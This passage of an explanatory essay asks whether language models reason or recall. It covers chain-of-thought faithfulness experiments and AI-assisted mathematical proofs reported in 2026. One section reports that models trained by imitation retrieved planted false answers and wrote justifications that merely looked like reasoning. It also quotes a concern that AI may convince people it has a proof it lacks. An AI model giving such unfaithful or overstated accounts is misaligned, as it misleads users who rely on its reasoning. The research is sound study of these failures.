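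The second network solved mazes about as well as the first, and did better on mazes of an unfamiliar type. The first network often wrote an invalid record and then a correct path. Rewarding correct paths through reinforcement learning improved the paths but did not consistently make the records more valid. A record's length also had little to do with how much searching the maze required.

This is good evidence that a correct answer can follow unsound steps. Since the mazes were new and the records could not have helped the network recall a path, it must have calculated the path somewhere rather than retrieved it, perhaps using the irrelevant text much as other networks use dots.

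The content of the working may still matter in some cases. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same laboratory, reports that accuracy was high when all the records were correct and when all were swapped, but fell when the training data mixed the two. If the network always ignored the content, the mixture should have done no harm. A network trained only on swapped records can learn that they are irrelevant, whereas a language model has learned from human text, in which the steps usually do lead to the answer.

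Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, therefore measured how much each step matters in the chains of thought of large open models. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, asked the model for its final answer immediately after that step, and looked at how the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. If $p(c,s)$ is the probability of the original answer, with $c$ and $s$ equal to 1 when the earlier steps and the step itself are intact and 0 when they are altered, the step's score is

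$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(|p(1,1)-p(1,0)| + |p(0,1)-p(0,0)|\Big)$$

Suppose a model solves the baker's problem and then checks that 84 − 30 is 54. If the earlier steps are intact, altering the check might lower the probability of 54 only from 0.95 to 0.93. If the earlier steps are altered, including the intact check might raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.45. The score is the average of these two changes, 0.21. The second comparison is needed because a check that adds little when the earlier steps are right can still help when one of them is wrong.

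On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B had a score of 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi K2.6. When the team removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another model's chains and asked for the answer again, accuracy barely fell, but it quickly collapsed when they removed the highest-scoring steps.

The low scores partly reflect the method. Altering the second step of a fifty-step solution may hardly affect an answer that the model has to give immediately afterwards, because the model could not have worked out the answer by then, even though the third step may still depend on the second. Deleting steps from a finished solution has the same weakness, since a step may have been needed to produce the solution even if it can be removed afterwards. A better test is whether a model can learn to leave the steps out.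 After Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron 3 Nano on shortened chains, it wrote a third fewer tokens on MATH and was still right 88% of the time. So some of the text is padding, but the steps with high scores do affect the answer.

### Reasoning against memory

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares how strongly a model's chain of thought and its memory influence its answer. The researchers used multiple-choice questions that the model already answered correctly. For a question whose right answer is A, they added a sentence to the chain of thought claiming that a reliable expert favours B, and they trained the model to associate the question with C. The model's final answer shows which influence was strongest.

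Both methods changed some answers in every model tested. With R1-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1, about 38% of answers to mathematics and logic questions followed the false hint and another 38% followed the false memory. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, each figure was about 26%. Both methods changed answers less often in larger models, and generally less often in mathematics and logic than in other subjects.

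Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning dominates in larger models and in those trained by reinforcement learning. The results with false memories support this conclusion better than the results with hints. A hint that cites an expert's opinion gives no argument, so a model that ignores it may be reasoning well or may have already settled on its answer.

The most direct evidence comes from tracking the scores of the right answer and the planted false one through the chain of thought. In some examples the false answer scored higher at first, but its lead shrank as the model wrote more steps, and the right answer finally overtook it. In those examples the written working does seem to have overcome the false memory. In others the false answer stayed ahead throughout. Models trained by imitation were especially likely to retrieve the planted answer and write a plausible justification for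 it that looked like reasoning.

This matters for RLVR too, because a model that remembers the right answer earns the same reward as one that works it out. Wang and colleagues tried making R1-Llama-8B forget memorised answers during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy in mathematics and logic rose from 72.5% before training to 89.1%, compared with 86.9% for ordinary GRPO. The gain over GRPO is small, but it suggests that memorised answers had been hindering training.

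### Remembering by thinking

Written working also helps with questions that seem to need no reasoning, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage before it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction.

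By this measure, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34%. When models trained to reason could think first, they recovered 40–65% of the stored but unrecalled facts. The figure was only 5–20% for facts they had not stored, so thinking mostly helped them recall stored facts rather than work out new ones. It helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions.

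In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced its chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on another from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the extra length itself was useful. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition worsened the results on the first set.

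With its real chains of thought, the model scored about 28% and 57%, so the empty text seems to have provided most of the benefit on a single attempt. The content mattered more when the model had many attempts. For example, Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal immediately, but did so after listing the kings before him. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from such chains, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the benefit and worked much better than meaningless text of the same length.

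False facts in a chain of reasoning made a right answer less likely. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared chains for the same question.

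The list of kings is the best support here for Kambhampati's account, because the model writes related text that helps it recall the answer. The repeated sentence fits his account less well because it contains no reminder, and that result suggests that finding a stored fact can itself take computation. These results also make it harder to interpret any test that compares answers with and without written working. If a model improves when it can write first, it may have reasoned its way to the answer or remembered something it needed.

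## Solved research problems and everyday professional work

A model that does better when it can write before answering may be reasoning its way to the answer or recalling it from its training data. Open research problems remove part of this doubt, because a solution nobody has written down cannot be in the training data, although all the ideas behind it may be.

Problems listed as open sometimes turn out to have old solutions. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an AI enthusiast, announced that a language model had solved a Paul Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). A team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 Erdős problems listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

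Unpublished drafts in training data are a subtler risk. In September 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and a colleague had been working on related problems and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster said OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but gave no answer when he asked again about training. This is far from evidence that the model had seen the drafts, but it means outsiders cannot easily establish what was new to a model, even when the problem was certainly open.

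### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of pairs of dots exactly an inch apart grows as the number of dots, $n$, increases. With nine dots, a line gives eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

A large square grid gives about $2n$ pairs, because each dot has four neighbours at distance 1 and every pair involves two dots. Erdős found more pairs by using longer distances. Each dot has 12 others at distance 5, since 25 is both $5^2 + 0^2$ and $3^2 + 4^2$. That makes about $6n$ pairs, and shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns them into unit distances. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs is about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ for some constant $C$. The extra exponent slowly shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that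 no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number.

The model that OpenAI announced in May found arrangements of $n$ dots with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for a fixed $\delta$ above zero and infinitely many values of $n$. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Even with $10^{100}$ dots, $n^{1.014}$ is only about 25 times $n$, but any fixed $\delta$ above zero disproves the conjecture.

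The dots in Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers $a + bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. Erdős kept this number system fixed and used more and more primes, while the new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses an infinite sequence of larger and larger number systems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and traced many of its ingredients to earlier work. Number theorists already knew that suitable sequences exist, and others had used them to design codes, but applying them to a question about points in the plane was new.

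That step was harder to see than it sounds. Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explains that the natural generalisation, replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed one, gives exactly the same bound. Anyone who tried a few systems would have concluded that the choice of system made no difference. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions often fail.

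Tim Gowers proposes a way to measure how far a proof like this lies from known mathematics. Find the shortest set of hints, $k$ bits long, from which an expert could reconstruct the proof in time $t$. The difficulty is then roughly

$$2^k + t$$

The measure includes the first term because a solver without the hints could try every sequence of $k$ bits. There are about a thousand sequences of 10 bits and about a trillion of 40 bits. The measure resembles the one Vergara-Browne and colleagues used for post-training, with human experts in place of the model's weights.

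For the unit distance proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the number systems grow while the primes stay bounded. Gowers guesses that the hints are fairly short in total. If so, a patient solver with very wide mathematical knowledge could find the proof by trying many routes. The Mathematical Association of America column *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* gives a similar account, in which the model assumed that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one worked.

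Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought and was more impressed. The model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. It went quickly through ideas from many fields, then worked methodically once it had the right one. Shankar concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". I think the two views are compatible, because a few words can be enough to hint at an ingenious idea.

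Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by chance, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He also expected that models would soon solve problems whose solutions would be harder to dismiss, and they did so in less than five months.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose everyone in a group has a number from 0 to 4, and a long list of rules relates the numbers, such as "Ben's number is Amy's plus 2", with counting starting again at 0 after 4. If all the rules can be true at once, finding the numbers is easy. You can guess Amy's number, use the rules to work out everyone else's, and try another guess if they clash. If even a few rules are wrong, this method fails, because one wrong rule spoils every number that depends on it.

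Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that no other method works well either. He proposed that if the numbers can take enough different values, it is NP-hard even to distinguish lists in which 99% of the rules can hold from lists in which at most 1% can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a vast range of other problems, which few experts think possible. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to approximate many practical optimisation problems even slightly better than a standard technique does.

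OpenAI published a proof on October 6, along with hundreds of other results from an internal model. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, started reading it that night. Proofs in this area often encode each number as a long string of bits, so that a test can catch inconsistent answers by checking only a few bits. The classic choice, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the number, which takes 32 bits for a number from 0 to 4. Moshkovitz found that the proof used neither the long code nor its known shorter relative. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which is built recursively.

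This was a first impression, and some of the strangeness may come from the writing, which she called horrible. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble one claim from pieces scattered across the paper, and she still suspects that a more natural proof exists. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists also rushed out a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread. The AI proof comes with a version in Lean, so Aaronson was "pretty sure" the next day that it is a proof, even though no human seemed to have understood it yet.

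OpenAI began training the model on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By September 1 OpenAI had noticed a "step change" in its performance, and by September 5 the model had resolved Navier–Stokes. Pre-training a frontier model from scratch normally takes much longer than eight days, so the August training was probably a later stage applied to an existing model. If so, more text was not the main cause of the improvement.

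The average result in the October release took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Unique Games proof may have needed far more computation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

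There are 78,498 primes below a million. A smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the range. At a million, the error could not exceed about 550. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

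This was a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since his student days. By his account, he steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem, and Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps. Claude made this analogy work where others had not. The argument derives from a method Stepanov had used on a related problem.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an independent check in which all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, separately written checking program found no errors. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the famous one, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, so Rubinstein also explains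 why the formal statements mean what they should. Human understanding of the proof is well behind the formal verification. Rubinstein's guide runs to 265 pages, and its November 22 version still assumed thirteen statements without proof.

The choice of problem also matters. Marcus had complained that the Erdős result came without a count of failures, and the counts that exist show few successes. In May, for example, Google DeepMind's agent solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried. A company that attempts hundreds of problems will announce the ones that suited its model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), replies that nobody picked the Riemann hypothesis after the result, because people had named it as a warning sign for decades.

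### What the proof checkers did

In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence provided another example, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's research system, which runs an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

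| Problem | Who or what found the proof | Part played by Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | A general-purpose reasoning model, in one attempt | None in the search; mathematicians checked the proof |
| Navier–Stokes | Agents running an internal OpenAI model, in about 88 hours | GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean afterwards, in 17 hours |
| Unique Games | The same internal model | Confirmed the result; a part in the search is not known |
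| Aaronson–Ambainis | A research system built around an Anthropic model | Confirmed the result; a part in the search is not known |
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician working with Claude | The published proof is itself Lean code |

A proof checker contributes no ideas, but it can make a model useful even when its proofs are rarely correct. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. Without a checker, the user would have no quick way to find a correct proof among a thousand plausible ones. With Lean, the user can check every attempt automatically and has a 63% chance of finding at least one correct proof in a thousand attempts. A checker used this way fully qualifies as an outside reasoning program, and Kambhampati recommends essentially this arrangement.

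The unit distance proof did not come about that way. OpenAI (2026) adds that the model was not built specially for mathematics and had no program for searching through proof strategies. In the Navier–Stokes case, Lean was used only after the agents had their solution. The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Nobody writes 17 million lines of working code without running it, so Lean must have rejected many attempts along the way. Those rejections may have led to changes in the argument or only to corrections in the code.

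Hobbyists have had some success with a much weaker check. Liam Price, Barreto's collaborator, asks a chatbot for a solution, gives it to a fresh copy of the same chatbot to criticise, and repeats this until the solution looks sound. The pair used this method and some careful prompting to solve a divisibility problem with GPT-5.2 Pro in January, and a separate tool then certified the proof. Kambhampati's laboratory had found that self-criticism made older models' plans worse, so models may have become better at judging their own work, at least in mathematics. But Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final solutions, so he has to find people who can.

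Mistakes get through when no checker is involved. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the theoretical computer science papers, quotes a warning in the repository for OpenAI's October release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Three days after the release, Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* ran a headline saying that cracks had appeared in OpenAI's "wall of proofs". Melanie Matchett Wood, who also contributed to the *Remarks*, expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

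None of these systems tests whether text and RLHF are enough, because all of them, as far as anyone outside knows, are built on reasoning models. A model not trained specifically for mathematics may still have practised on a very large number of mathematical problems during general training. The program that marks answers may therefore have shaped the model's weights months before the search began.

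### Does stitching explain a new construction?

To those who doubt that the unit distance model reasoned by itself, Bubeck points to its chain of thought, but the version OpenAI published is a summary that two experts wrote with the help of Codex. Kambhampati gave Quanta Magazine a rival account, in which such a model imitates the look of reasoning steps, "stitching together" a plausible result that someone or something then verifies.

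Much of the unit distance proof fits this description, since the pieces were in the literature, but the description does not easily explain the verification. The model had no outside check on which of its many ideas had worked, yet it dropped the failures and developed the one that succeeded. Even if it was combining known pieces, it was also judging whether one step followed from another, which is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. Kambhampati can reply that rewards for checked answers had trained this judgement into the model. That is probably true, but making that reply means conceding that the model now has this judgement.

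The Unique Games proof is even harder to explain as retrieval, because it uses a code that nobody had described. The model could have assembled the code from familiar operations such as recursion, and in that sense everything in the proof may have precedents. But human mathematicians also assemble new objects from familiar operations, so a version of approximate retrieval that covers this case no longer distinguishes models from people. Gowers's measure could make the hypothesis testable again. If models mainly stitch together known ideas, they should solve problems whose proofs need few hints and fail on those that need many. Once experts understand the October results, they could test this by estimating the length of the hints each proof needs.

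Some evidence from the same months does favour Kambhampati. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was. A sound reasoner would not need this framing, but a model that continues text plausibly might, because most writing about an open problem ends without a solution.

### Work that has no answer key

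Most professional work has no automatic checker like Lean. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying which findings mattered.

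Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This may partly explain why they relied on first attempts, since writing five drafts helps only if the writer can tell which is best. In mathematics, Lean can identify a correct proof even when the model prefers an incorrect one, but no program can do the same for a research report.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) points the other way. It tested research judgement by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Compared with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. The best models' efficiency has been doubling about every three months, so on that trend they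 would have matched the experts less than four months earlier.

We can judge a model's choice of experiment by the number the experiment soon produces, even though the choice looks like a matter of taste and no program can grade it when the model makes it. This is close to Silver and Sutton's recommendation to base rewards on consequences instead of a rater's opinion. The consequences of a report for a research group are slow and hard to measure.

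### Does competence follow the checks?

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". If automatic checks were the main influence on what models learn, each new model should improve most where a program can mark the answer. OpenAI published scores for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a wide range of tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
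|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| HealthBench Professional (marked by another language model) | 60.5% | 63.4% |

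Percentages in different rows are not comparable, because a test can be difficult for many reasons. The changes within each row are more useful, and they fit the prediction only loosely. Scores in mathematics and program analysis rose a great deal, while scores on design and health questions, where marking takes judgement, barely changed. But software engineering scores also barely changed, even though code is easy to run and test. The AutomationBench score more than doubled but is still below 50%.

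There are other reasons why mathematics might be ahead. Mathematicians write out their steps, and learning theory suggests that models learn far more from text that includes the working than from text with only results. Much professional work leaves few such records, since people rarely write down why they cut a paragraph or ignored an odd figure. A mathematical problem is also self-contained, whereas a task at Epoch AI depends on what its staff already know about their readers and their earlier work. Finally, success in mathematics is visible because results can be checked, but nobody could quickly confirm that a model's idea about history or management was excellent.

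In Epoch AI's grading, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, most of which have definite answers. Two models with almost the same ability on checkable problems can therefore differ widely in work that people have to judge. Something in their training other than checkable problems must account for the gap. Better human feedback is one possibility, but neither company has published enough about its methods for outsiders to tell.
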